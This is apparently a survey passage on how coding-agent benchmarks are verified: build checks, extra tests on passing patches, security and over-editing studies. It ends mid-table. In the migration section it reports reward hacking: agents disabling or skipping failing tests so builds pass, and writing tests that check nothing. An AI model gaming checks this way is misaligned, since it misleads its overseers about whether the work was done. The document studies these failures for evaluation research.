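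The regression figures are more trustworthy than the pass rates. Since there are no hidden tests, an agent can pass by writing tests that check nothing. Yan and Kjolstad used two language models as judges to look for such tests, and the judges flagged them in 25.5% of the Qwen3 runs on which they reached a verdict and 17.9% of the Gemini 3.1 runs. Agents could also have hidden regressions by weakening the existing tests, but the judges flagged weakened tests in fewer than 2% of any agent's runs. The results come from one unusual codebase, so the ranking may not carry over to other kinds of software, such as web applications.

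TensorBench's results don't show how many of the broken tests were really failed builds. Scorch compiles much of its C++ while the tests run, so a compile error in that code shows up as a failed test.

### Moving projects to a newer version of Java

Migration means moving a project to a newer version of its language or libraries. The program should do exactly what it did before, so a successful build and the existing tests almost fully describe the task. That also gives agents a strong incentive to remove any test that prevents them from succeeding.

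*FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) collects 228 Java projects that build on Java 8 but not on Java 17, and whose tests run at least half of the code. For a migration to succeed, the project must compile, the original tests must pass, and coverage (the share of lines that the tests run) must fall by no more than five percentage points. The table shows how many projects remained after each check. OpenRewrite is a tool that applies fixed rules without a language model.

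| | Compiles | Tests also pass | Coverage also holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8% | 63.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 34.2% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.9% | 13.7% | 10.7% |
| OpenRewrite | 54.4% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

The coverage rule is meant to catch reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the measure without doing the task. In DaisyDiff, a tool for comparing web pages, two tests failed on Java 17, and Gemini 2.5 Flash edited the build file so that they no longer ran. In another project, GPT-4.1 added a condition to a failing test so that it would be skipped on newer versions of Java. The build succeeded in both cases.

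o3-mini's failure in a third project was less deliberate. It fixed every compile error, but the program could no longer find a component that tracks the shipping of orders. The code around the component caught the error and wrote it to a log, so the test passed. Only the fall in coverage showed that part of the program had stopped running.

May and colleagues set the limit at a five-point loss of coverage after examining 50 migrations by hand. In that sample, migrations without reward hacking never lost more than 2.5 points, and every loss above five points came from reward hacking. About one in six of Gemini 2.5 Flash's migrations with passing tests exceeded the limit. The true share of reward-hacked migrations is probably higher, because many of those in the sample lost less than five points and would not have exceeded the limit.

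In *MigrationBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) guard against the same tricks differently. They require the project to keep all its test methods under their old names and to run at least as many test cases as before. They also check that the compiled files are in Java 17's format. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 met all these requirements on 71.67% of 300 difficult projects. When the code only had to compile, the figure was 97.67%.

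So 78 of the 300 projects compiled but did not pass the full check. More may be broken, since half the projects have eight test cases or fewer, and Liu, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their full check is no stronger than compilation for code that no test runs.

The two sets of safeguards miss different problems. Counting test cases would reveal that Gemini 2.5 Flash excluded two tests, even if those tests covered very little code. But a test that silently skips its body keeps its name and may still count as having run, so GPT-4.1's trick could pass unless coverage is measured too. Running the base revision's copy of that test would expose the change but wouldn't show whether it was acceptable, because the test relied on an internal detail of Java 8 that no longer exists and had to change somehow.

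### What a successful build is worth now

Current agents rarely fail because of compile errors, even when they have no compiler. *BC-Bench* (Sun and Hansen, 2026) tested agents on 101 bug fixes in AL, a compiled language for Microsoft's business software. Little AL code is public, so models have had few examples to learn from. By default, the agents could read and edit the code but not compile it.

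Claude Opus 4.6, running in GitHub Copilot, made five attempts at each fix and failed in 176 of the 505 attempts. Sun and Hansen sorted the failures by cause:

| Cause | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Right place, wrong fix | 78 |
| Edited the wrong file | 52 |
| Right file, wrong place | 32 |
| Did not build | 10 |
| Ran out of time | 4 |

Only 2% of all attempts produced code that did not build. "Wrong place" means that the patch did not overlap the reference patch. A bug can sometimes be fixed elsewhere, so the division between the first three rows is approximate, but this does not affect the count of failed builds.

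*AgenticRepair* (2026) reports a similar result for an agent that tried to repair security holes in 300 cases. Of its 80 failures, 53 were patches in a format that could not be applied, and 25 compiled but left the hole open. That leaves at most two that failed to compile.

*OpenHarmony Bench* (2026), from Huawei and two Chinese universities, sets 153 tasks in apps for the OpenHarmony operating system. After each edit, it builds the app, installs it on a device and operates it as a user would. One task asks for a chat box that does four things, including growing when the message is long and showing a "Send" button once there is text, and all four must work.

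Across eight models, 94.77% to 100% of the finished projects built, but only 48.36% to 58.39% of the tasks were complete. The benchmark gives agents a limited number of chances to repair compile errors before the final build, so the build rate is a poor measure of how many compile errors their first drafts had.

When nearly all of a model's edits build, a successful build is almost no evidence that an edit works. If 95% of the edits build and 58% work, a successful build raises the chance that an edit works only from 58% to about 61%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash in FreshBrew, it raises the chance of a good migration from 52% to 66%. The tasks are too different to show a trend, but on any task, the closer the build rate is to 100%, the less a successful build can raise the chance that an edit works.

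Checking whether code builds and runs is still useful, because agents on longer jobs can hand over code that doesn't work at all. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) examined 263 failures on tasks whose requirements change along the way. Of these, 69 (26.2%) fell into a category covering code that did not build, had type errors or crashed when run. In that category, 65 of the 69 met none of the final requirements, while 58 of the 70 failures caused by wrong behaviour met some of them. In 59 of the 263 cases, the agent had kept adding changes before getting back to a working version.

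The build is therefore worth keeping as a required check, especially since it takes few resources to run, but it is a poor way to compare agents or choose between their patches.

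## Passing patches re-tested with more tests

Passing a benchmark's tests is better evidence that a patch works than a successful build, but those tests cover only part of what a patch can get wrong. To find out how much they miss, several research groups have run additional tests on patches that a benchmark accepted and counted the failures. The extra tests can come from the project's developers or from a program that writes tests. Someone then has to decide whether each failure is due to a fault in the patch or in the test.

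### Patches that fit the tests and little else

The method is older than coding agents. GenProg, an early tool for automated program repair, starts with a program that fails at least one test in its test suite. It deletes code or copies code from elsewhere in the program until a version passes every test. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs in C programs.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined those patches and found a correct one for only 2 of the 105 bugs. For 37 of the 55, no patch gave the right output even on the test suite's own inputs, because some tests checked only that the program exited without an error code. Another 110 patches did give the right outputs, but 104 of them were equivalent to deleting functionality. Removing a feature that crashes is an easy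 way to pass if no other test uses it. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found correct patches for three bugs, one more than GenProg.

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, published the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the problem with a second set of tests. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small C programs from students on an introductory course. Each program had one test suite that the instructor wrote from the assignment and another that came mostly from a test generator run on a model solution. GenProg and a similar tool searched for patches using the instructor's tests, and the researchers then ran the second suite on the patched programs. The median patch from either tool passed all the instructor's tests but only 75% of the second suite. If a program had passed most of its tests before patching, both tools were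 more likely to break something than to fix something.

Smith and colleagues call this overfitting, a machine learning term for when a model does well on its training examples but worse on new ones. The students overfitted too, and the tools did no worse than the students.

GenProg tries one patch after another against the tests, but an agent working on SWE-bench doesn't see the tests that will score it, so it can't fit its patch to them unless it has memorised them. The agent can still make mistakes that the tests miss, and how often that happens has to be measured separately.

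### Running the developers' complete test suite

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) re-tested 877 passing patches on SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, three leading agents of the time.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so Wang and colleagues first ran all the project's existing test files, once with the agent's patch and once with the reference patch. They counted the agent's patch as wrong if any test passed with the reference patch but failed with the agent's. To exclude flaky tests, they reran each such test 20 times with the reference patch. They also ignored tests of coding style, such as a check for spaces at the ends of lines.

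Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed, which lowered the three agents' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points. One of the 68 was CodeStory's patch for a Django task about encoding session data in an older format. It passed the tests that SWE-bench ran but failed a test of Django's existing decoder, apparently because the decoder could not read the new code's output.

A project that runs its whole test suite before merging would catch all 68. The benchmark could do the same, but its test runs would take longer.

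### Writing tests that tell two patches apart

The complete suite can only reveal a fault that some developer's test happens to cover. To look for others, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which writes tests that give different results for an agent's patch and the reference patch:

1. Run the project's tests with each patch and record which functions call which. Use this record to find functions that the tests call directly and that lead to the changed code.
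2. Choose up to ten of these functions, preferring those closest to the change.
3. Give a language model (GPT-4o mini) both patches and the relevant code, and ask it for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other.
4. Run each test 20 times with each patch. Keep it only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

The first step limits PatchDiff to functions that developers already test, since they usually have definite expectations of how those should behave.

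PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and 215 of those 260 had passed the complete test suite. Wang and colleagues took a sample of 77 and worked out what caused each difference:

| Cause of the difference | Patches |
|---|---|
| Both patches change the same behaviour, but in slightly different ways | 36 (46.8%) |
| The agent's patch changes something that the reference patch doesn't | 21 (27.3%) |
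| The two patches have no change in common | 16 (20.8%) |
| The agent's patch lacks a change that the reference patch makes | 4 (5.2%) |

The agents did too much about five times as often as they did too little. In 13 of the 21 patches with extra changes, the agent added code for special cases, such as an additional safety check. Such code can make a program more reliable, but it can also introduce a fault or override something the developers wanted.

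When an agent's patch behaves differently from the reference patch, the agent's patch can be the better one. One SymPy task involves converting Python tuples to text. A tuple with one element needs a comma, as in `(1,)`, and both patches add it. But the reference patch adds a comma to every tuple, even an empty one, producing `(,)`, which is a syntax error in Python. The agent's patch correctly writes an empty tuple as `()`.

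### Deciding which differences are errors

Wang and colleagues judged the 77 patches by hand, using the issue text, the test results and the code. They found 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

One of the 22 involves `Point2D`, the SymPy class for points on a plane. SymPy is supposed to reject points with imaginary coordinates, but it also rejected ordinary points when automatic evaluation was off. CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off. Ordinary points then work, which was the requested fix, but points with imaginary coordinates are accepted too. PatchDiff generated a test that creates a point with an imaginary coordinate and checks for an error, and the patch fails it.

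Eleven of the 22 were regressions like this one. Six more fixed only part of the problem. The complete test suite would have caught half of the 22.

An issue in Matplotlib, a plotting library, shows why so many cases stayed open. Saving a figure crashed because one of its parts, the canvas, could not be saved. CodeStory's patch leaves the canvas out, so the figure loads without one, while the reference patch makes the canvas available after loading. The issue doesn't specify which behavior users need.

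From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of all passing patches were wrong and that this inflated the agents' scores by about six percentage points. They counted every undecided patch as correct; counting them all as wrong would give about 31%. They also counted a patch as correct if it passed the complete suite and PatchDiff found no difference, although a stronger model than GPT-4o mini might have found one. So 11% is probably too low, though with only 77 patches in the sample, chance could move it by nearly three points either way.

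### Correcting a leaderboard

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran extra tests on patches from most of the agents on two public leaderboards, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite (a 300-task subset). Their test generator uses GPT-4o and is given the issue, the original tests and the code, but not the agent's patch. When an agent's patch and the reference patch gave different results on a new test, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests had been inadequate.

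In one such task, the charting library seaborn needed to fit a curve through data with missing values. A patch from an IBM agent dropped missing values from the x column and the y column separately. This works in the original test, which removes the x and y values from the same rows. The new test removes a single x value, so the patch leaves the columns with different lengths and the function raises an error.

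Yu and colleagues found inadequate tests in 36 tasks. Of these, 26 were in SWE-bench Verified, despite the earlier screening by 93 developers. Agents had produced 584 passing patches for those 26 tasks, and 92 (15.7%) were wrong. That share applies only to tasks whose tests were known to be weak, so it is not an error rate for the whole benchmark.

The scoring program also had a fault. SWE-bench uses the test log to determine which tests passed, and it misread entries that ran over more than one line. In one Django task, it recorded "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Such errors affected 271 of the 500 Verified tasks. Correcting them exposed 79 patches that should not have passed, some of which the new tests had also caught.

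Together, the new tests and the corrected log reader removed 345 passes, 169 of them on Verified, where 11 of the 45 agents changed rank. Amazon's agent had led an agent called devlo there by 55% to 54.2%, but both dropped to 53.6%.

The 169 patches come to fewer than four per agent, or less than one percentage point, compared with about six points in the PatchDiff study. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. UTBoost's tests are based on predictions of what an agent might get wrong, while PatchDiff's model receives both patches and can target the difference between them. Wang and colleagues also ran the complete test suite and extrapolated from a sample, whereas Yu and colleagues counted only the errors they had found.

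### Newer models and larger tasks

In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-tested 4,487 passing patches by recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6. They replaced the human judge with a second agent.

The first agent, which runs on GPT-5.5, splits the task description into separate requirements. It then reads the patch, looks for code that the benchmark's tests never run, and writes tests for any requirement that the patch may have missed. A test counts only if it passes with the reference patch and fails with the patch being checked. The second agent checks that the task description really requires what each test checks, and discards tests that only capture an incidental choice in the reference patch. Yao and colleagues reject a patch if it fails at least one of the remaining tests.

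| Benchmark | Passing patches | Rejected | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 (18.2%) | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| All | 4,487 | 1,545 (34.4%) | 50.6% | 33.2% |

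The overall figure of 34.4% mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied four-fifths of the rejected patches. On SWE-bench Verified, the score fell by about six points, close to what Wang and colleagues estimated for much weaker agents. The rates on SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE are higher, probably because their tasks are larger. When a task has more requirements, a fixed set of tests can miss more of them. DeepSWE had this problem even though its creators wrote its tests by hand specifically for the benchmark.

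Some of the rejected patches were plainly broken. One SWE-bench Pro task is to make Navidrome, a music server, store the locations of each album's image files, which requires a new column in its database. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that collects the file names but didn't add the column. The benchmark runs one test for this task, which checks only that the program finds the image file. Navidrome's existing tests fail with the error "no such column", but the benchmark doesn't run them.

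Another patch by the same model passed because the test data were too simple. Open Library, a book catalogue, needed a safe way to move readers' notes from one book record to another. If the destination already has a conflicting note, the code should keep both notes, count the failure and move the rest. The patch instead abandons the whole move and reports one failure, however many conflicts there are. The benchmark's test has only one note, with one conflict, so the patch gives the right answer. Yao and colleagues don't accuse the model of cheating, because the task description mentions "one failure".

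The study's weakness is that language models made all the judgements, and Yao and colleagues don't report having people check a sample. Results from a cheaper version of their method give some reason for caution. This version takes the failing tests found for a few patches and runs them on every other patch for the same task. On the three benchmarks where they tried it, the cheaper version rejected 1,863 patches and the full version rejected 1,265. The full version rejected only 49.2% of the patches that the cheaper version rejected.

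Either the full version misses many faults or many of the shared tests are unfair. Yao and colleagues mainly blame vague task descriptions, which would make the shared tests unfair. Without a human check, it's hard to know how far to trust the 43.5% for DeepSWE. The individual cases are more convincing because anyone can run the failing test and read the requirement.

### Tests that reject valid work

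One of the vague descriptions is for Textual, a library for building text-based interfaces. The task adds a setting called `is_following_end` to a scrolling log but never defines it. The setting could mean that the view is at the bottom of the log, or that the view is at the bottom and automatic scrolling is on. The reference patch uses the second meaning. All 30 passing patches that Yao and colleagues examined use the first, so all 30 failed a generated test that was correct only for the reference patch.

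To avoid penalising such patches, Yao and colleagues don't reject a patch for skipping a requirement if the description doesn't state it and more than half of the models skip it. They blame the description instead. By this rule, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks have at least one ambiguous requirement. They acknowledge that the rule can be too lenient, because several models may misread a clear task in the same way.

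The reference patch can also be incomplete. If it misses a task requirement, a good test for that requirement fails on the reference patch, and TestJack discards the test.

These studies re-test only patches that a benchmark accepted, so they can lower a score but never raise it. Benchmarks also reject correct patches, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found, and re-testing passing patches does not find those. The lower scores are therefore better described as scores with some false passes removed than as the agents' true success rates.

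### When a model writes tests for faulty code

Researchers can check every new test in a benchmark against the reference patch, but developers deciding whether to merge a new edit have no such patch. If they ask a model to write tests from the edited code, it may write tests that count whatever the code does as correct, including its faults.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They took 145 merged pull requests from three Python projects: SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They made 60,780 faulty versions from these, each with one small change, such as a reversed comparison. They kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed but that a model, when shown the correct code, could write a test to detect.

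For each remaining fault, Claude Haiku 4.5 received the code from before the pull request and the faulty code from after it, and wrote a test for the changed lines. This produced tests for 16,416 faults. Charoosaei and colleagues ran each test on the faulty code and on the correct code:

| Faulty code | Correct code | Effect of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Locks the fault in | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
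| Fails | Passes | Reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes | Passes | Misses the fault | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails | Fails | Is itself invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In every project, the generated tests enforced at least three times as many faults as they revealed. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so a call with the default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that expects this error, so the test passes on the faulty code and will fail when somebody repairs it.

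Part of the cause is that test generators normally keep a test only if it passes on the code they are given, and a test that passes on faulty code can't reveal the fault. Charoosaei and colleagues found some fault-revealing tests only because they also kept tests that still failed when the model ran out of attempts.

Once merged, these tests tend to stay wrong. Charoosaei and colleagues followed them through up to 49 later pull requests, and 83% to 91% still accepted the faulty behavior at the end. Nearly all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code. The projects' own tests later exposed the fault in 36% of cases in SciPy, but in only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

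The exact rates may not carry over to real mistakes, because the faults were artificial and some were unrealistic. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also a small model, and a stronger one might notice more often that the code looks wrong. That would help little if the generator then discarded the failing test or had the model revise it until it passed.

Charoosaei and colleagues recommend taking the expected results from the specification or the pull request description instead of the code, and treating a failing generated test as a possible sign of a fault in the code. A project could also generate tests from the base revision and run them on the edited code. The expected results of those tests can't be based on a fault that the edit introduces, though they may be based on older faults. A failure would show that the edit had changed some behaviour, and a person would have to decide whether the change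 was intended. That decision can be hard even with a reference patch, as Wang and colleagues found with 51 of their 77 patches.

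## Passing patches checked for cross-file breaks, insecure code and unneeded changes

Additional tests reveal only the faults they trigger. A patch can pass them all and still read a setting that doesn't exist, leave the code open to attack, or rewrite code unrelated to the request. Researchers look for these problems by comparing the new code with the rest of the project, running tests that developers wrote after discovering real security flaws, and splitting patches into parts to see which are needed.

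### Code that doesn't fit the rest of the project

Code can look correct and still depend on something that the project doesn't contain. Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, built detectors for such mismatches. The detectors don't run the program. They list the project's settings, packages, files and interfaces, then look up what the generated code refers to:

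- A setting that the code reads must appear in one of the project's settings files.
- A package that the code imports must be on the project's list of dependencies. If it isn't, the detector also asks the public package registry whether the package exists, because language models sometimes invent one.
- A file that the code opens must exist, and a function that promises to return a value must do so on every path.
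- Modules that exchange data must agree on names. If one sends a field called `user_name` and the other reads `username`, the detector reports a mismatch.

The check on settings is the easiest to follow. An environment variable is a value that a program receives from the machine it runs on, such as a password or the address of a database. One of Mothukuri and Parizi's examples is hypertropher-app, a public web application that somebody built with AI tools and that uses a database service called Supabase. The check has four steps:

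1. Find every place where the code reads an environment variable. One of them is `process.env.NEXT_PUBLIC_SUPABASE_URL`, the address of the database.
2. Ignore any that allow for a missing value, for example by supplying a default. This one doesn't.
3. Collect the names of all the variables in the project's settings files, such as `.env.example` and `docker-compose.yml`.
4. Report the variable if its name is not among them. Here it isn't.

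TypeScript's type checker accepts this code because reading any name from `process.env` is valid, whether or not the variable exists. If the variable doesn't exist, the program gets `undefined` instead of an address.

The app may still work for its owner, though. Developers often keep the real values out of a public repository because some are passwords, and enter them instead on the hosting company's website, where the detector can't check them. The detector can also miss a real fault. The online shop's renamed payment key appears in the test settings, so it would probably pass the check even though the live server lacks it.

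Mothukuri and Parizi tried their detectors on code by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 60 tasks from ten open-source projects in Python and TypeScript and varied how much of the project each model received, which gave 336 generations. The detectors reported 67 failures:

| Problem | Failures | Also found by a type checker |
|---|---|---|
| Missing file, field or return value | 29 | 2 |
| Mismatch between modules | 18 | 0 |
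| Undeclared environment variable | 12 | 0 |
| Reference to a module or function that doesn't exist | 5 | 0 |
| Undeclared or invented package | 3 | 0 |

Tests and security scanners found none of the 67 failures. These came from 42 generations, so seven in eight generations had none. Failures were most common on tasks that cut across several parts of a project, at about 45 per 100 generations, compared with 15 on the other tasks.

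Mothukuri and Parizi conclude that standard checks miss 97% of these failures. That percentage is based on 67 reports from their own detectors, of which they checked only 20 individually. All 20 were real violations of the rules above. The other 47 belong to the two largest categories, where they repeatedly adjusted the detectors to remove false alarms but had no independent reviewer check the remaining reports.

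The zero for tests is also hard to interpret, because Mothukuri and Parizi analysed the code before anyone had built an environment for it, and most test suites won't run without the project's packages installed. The detectors don't compare findings with the base revision, so if a model rewrites a file that already read an undeclared variable, the old problem counts against the model.

Both models date from 2024, and they wrote code from a prompt instead of exploring the project. A current agent can search for a setting's name with one command. The experiment suggests this would help prevent undeclared variables, since none of the 72 generations had one when the prompt included the files relevant to the task. But those 72 generations still had 18 failures of other kinds, while the 96 generations from the task description alone had 8 failures in total.

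Mothukuri and Parizi then ran the detectors on 43 real projects written largely or entirely by AI, and got 1,152 findings in 35 of them. Of these, 474 were undeclared or invented packages, which had been rare in the experiment. Some are probably false alarms, since the detector assumes that a Python package has the same name as the module it provides, which is often untrue. For example, code that imports `yaml` needs the PyYAML package. They also didn't compare these projects with ones written by people, so the total doesn't show that AI-written code is worse.

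There is therefore good evidence that such breaks occur, but only weak evidence of how often current agents cause them. The checks may still be worth running, because they take a median of 47 milliseconds per file and a developer can confirm most findings by looking for one name in one place.

### Working code that an attacker can exploit

To measure security, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, started from flaws that developers of open-source Python projects had introduced and later fixed. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks, which they made as follows:

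1. Take an edit that fixed a security flaw and go back to the version just before it.
2. Delete the feature that contained the flaw.
3. Have a language model write a request for the missing feature without mentioning security.

An agent then writes the feature. The project's ordinary tests check whether it works, and the tests the developers added with their fix check whether it is secure. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the flawed code passed the ordinary tests and failed the security tests, while the fixed code passed both. Because code that does nothing is hard to attack, a solution counts as secure only if it also works.

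In the original results, SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced the most working solutions. It produced working code on 57.0% of the tasks but working, secure code on only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions were insecure.

One task involves slow password hashing, which, as Augustin noted, keeps strangers from learning who has an account on a Django site. The function `verify_password()` has to take as long for an account with no usable password as for any other account. The agent's version returned immediately for such accounts. It gave the right answer, so the ordinary tests passed, but the faster reply reveals that the account exists.

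Warning the agent about specific weaknesses helped only a little. The standard prompt already contained a general reminder about security. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent which type of weakness to avoid, the share of secure solutions rose from 11.8% to 15.1%. When they had the agent choose the likely weaknesses itself, 14.5% of solutions were secure, but the share of working solutions fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. The agent picked about seven types per task and still often missed the right one.

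These rates don't show that agents write less secure code than people, because every task comes from a feature that a human developer got wrong. The original human code would score 0%. This choice of tasks also probably makes the rates much worse than they would be on ordinary features, many of which give an attacker little to exploit.

A security test can also be unfair if it demands one particular fix. Zhao and colleagues checked all the security tests by hand, rewrote those tied to the developers' own code, and cut the benchmark from 200 tasks to 186.

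Endor Labs, a security company, runs newer agents on tasks from the same benchmark. The table sets the original result beside the scores that Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, reports for the company:

| Model and agent | Works | Works and is secure | Working solutions that are insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-agent (original study) | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |
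| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 36.9% | 58% |

The newer agents are clearly better, though the first row is not strictly comparable with the rest. Endor Labs leaves out tasks whose security tests it considers too strict. It also removes credit when an agent finds the developers' fix online or in the project's history, or recalls it from training. It did this 38 times for Claude Opus 5, 17 times for Claude Fable 5.1 and never for GPT-6 Astra.

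Better programming alone does not explain gains in code security. Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* earlier listed Claude Opus 4.6, running in Cursor, as producing working solutions 84.4% of the time and secure ones 7.8% of the time. Claude Fable 5.1 has nearly the same rate of working code but more than four times the rate of secure code. Changes in scoring may explain some of that difference.

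Other tests of current models also show that the gap remains. Kadam tested thirteen models and found that security improves with general capability, but that the leading agents still write working, insecure code on about four in ten SusVibes tasks. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tested six agents on a different set of 450 tasks. They produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but none produced code that was both working and secure on more than 25.1%. The agents almost never avoided weaknesses that depended on an unstated policy, such as who may see a record.

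*SecureVibe* (2026) suggests a reason. It compared the steps behind secure and insecure solutions and found that the agent that produced the insecure ones was less than half as likely to plan for the unstated security requirements and test them. This fits the Django case, where nothing in the request would have prompted the agent to measure response time.

A project can't apply the SusVibes method to a new feature, because the security tests exist only after somebody has found the flaw. It can keep the tests from past fixes, which should fail if an edit brings back an old flaw. A static analyser can find some known dangerous patterns, but it would probably miss the early return in `verify_password()`, since returning early is normal in most code. Passing the tests is poor evidence that code handling passwords, permissions or input from strangers is safe, so a maintainer who understands the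 risks needs to read it.

### Changes that the task didn't need

Reviewing is harder when a patch contains more than it has to. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, all of Microsoft, measured how much of a passing patch an agent could have left out. They split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, put one block back to its old state, and reran the benchmark's tests. If a test fails, the patch needed the block. They then restore the block and try the next one. The result is a needed share for each patch:

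```
needed(b)    = 1 if the tests fail without block b, otherwise 0
needed share = (sum of needed(b) over all blocks) / (number of blocks)
```

They illustrate this with a function called `parse_date()`, which should return nothing when it receives an empty text but raises an error instead. The agent's patch has four blocks:

| Block | Tests without it | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the type of the input | Pass | No |
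| Handles empty text | Fail | Yes |
| Renames a local variable | Pass | No |
| Writes a debugging message to the log | Pass | No |

The needed share is 1/4. Removing blocks one at a time can make needed code look unneeded. If two blocks guard against the same error, the tests still pass when either one is removed, even though the patch needs one of them.

Goel and colleagues applied the method to 7,660 passing patches by 18 models, all running in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. Of these, 6,728 were for SWE-bench Verified and 932 for DeepSWE, which has larger tasks in five languages.

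On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers. This ratio overstates the excess because it counts the agents' tests but not the developers', which SWE-bench stores separately. Outside test files, the ratio is 1.09. For code alone, without documentation and comments, it is 0.86, so the agents changed slightly less than the developers.

Goel and colleagues count all test edits and all unneeded blocks as "extra edits". On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of these were tests, 13% were documentation and 21% were code. On DeepSWE, where most tasks ask for new features, 58% of the extra edits were code.

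In the average SWE-bench Verified patch, 11% of the code blocks were unneeded. This average is low partly because more than half of the patches have only one code block, which is nearly always needed to pass the tests. Across all patches combined, about 26% of the blocks were unneeded. Counted the same way, 33% of the blocks in the developers' patches were unneeded, so much of this "unneeded" code must be code that the tests don't check.

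#### What the unneeded code does

To find out, Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that call the changed code. They ran each script on the agent's full patch, on the patch without the block, and on the developers' patch, an approach modelled on PatchDiff. This worked for 3,559 unneeded blocks:

| Effect of the block | Blocks |
|---|---|
| Makes the code behave like the developers' patch | 1,263 (35.5%) |
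| Adds behaviour that the developers' patch lacks | 1,586 (44.6%) |
| Changes behaviour with no clear match | 302 (8.5%) |
| Makes no difference that the scripts could detect | 408 (11.5%) |

So 89% of the unneeded blocks changed behaviour, for example by raising or hiding an error on some input. They weren't all harmful, since those in the first row were useful code that the tests missed. Those in the second row are more suspect, although behaviour that the developers left out is sometimes an improvement, as with the agent that handled SymPy's empty tuples correctly.

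The comparison with developers depends on what counts as needed:

| A code block is needed if removing it | Agents | Developers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a test fail | 88.7% | 86.4% | +2.3 |
| Makes a test fail or loses behaviour found in the developers' patch | 92.5% | 97.0% | −4.5 |
| Makes a test fail or changes behaviour at all | 97.8% | 97.0% | +0.8 |

Agents write less unneeded code than developers when judged by the tests alone, but more under the stricter check in the second row. That check favours developers because it compares their patch with itself, so any block of theirs that affects behaviour automatically matches. An agent's code may not match if it solves the problem differently. The third row treats both sides the same way and shows agents slightly ahead, but it also gives them credit for every behaviour that nobody requested. None of the three is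 a fair comparison, so the safest conclusion is that agents and developers are close on these small tasks.

The differences between models are easier to trust, since every model's patches go through the same check. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of the tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per solved task, while Claude left 0.34. On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

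Goel and colleagues traced each of 3,987 unneeded code blocks to the step in which the agent wrote it. Agents wrote 83% of the blocks as part of the fix itself and only 154 blocks while exploring or reproducing the problem, although the researchers had expected much of the excess to be left over from debugging. Deleting scratch files and print statements at the end would therefore remove very little of it.

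#### Whether the agents' tests are any good

Most of the extra edits are tests. To check how well these tests catch bugs, Goel and colleagues put 1,962 small artificial bugs into passing patches for 271 tasks. The tests that the agents had added caught 68.1% of the bugs, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's tests. The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed.

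Charoosaei and colleagues generated tests for code that was already faulty, and those tests often treated the faults as correct behaviour. The result here looks more encouraging, but the agents were testing code that had passed the benchmark, and the bugs came afterwards. An agent's tests can therefore protect a good edit from later damage without being much evidence that the edit was good. A test that fails before the fix and passes after it would be better evidence, but only 8.7% of the patches with test edits had a record of one.

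#### Removing the excess automatically

A project with a new patch doesn't have the benchmark's tests, so Goel and colleagues tried ways of trimming patches without them. One was to show the model its own patch and have it drop every change it couldn't justify. Another was to revert blocks one after another for as long as the available tests still passed. The table judges the removals by the stricter check:

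| Method | Unneeded code blocks removed | Removals that were correct | Patches that still work |
|---|---|---|---|
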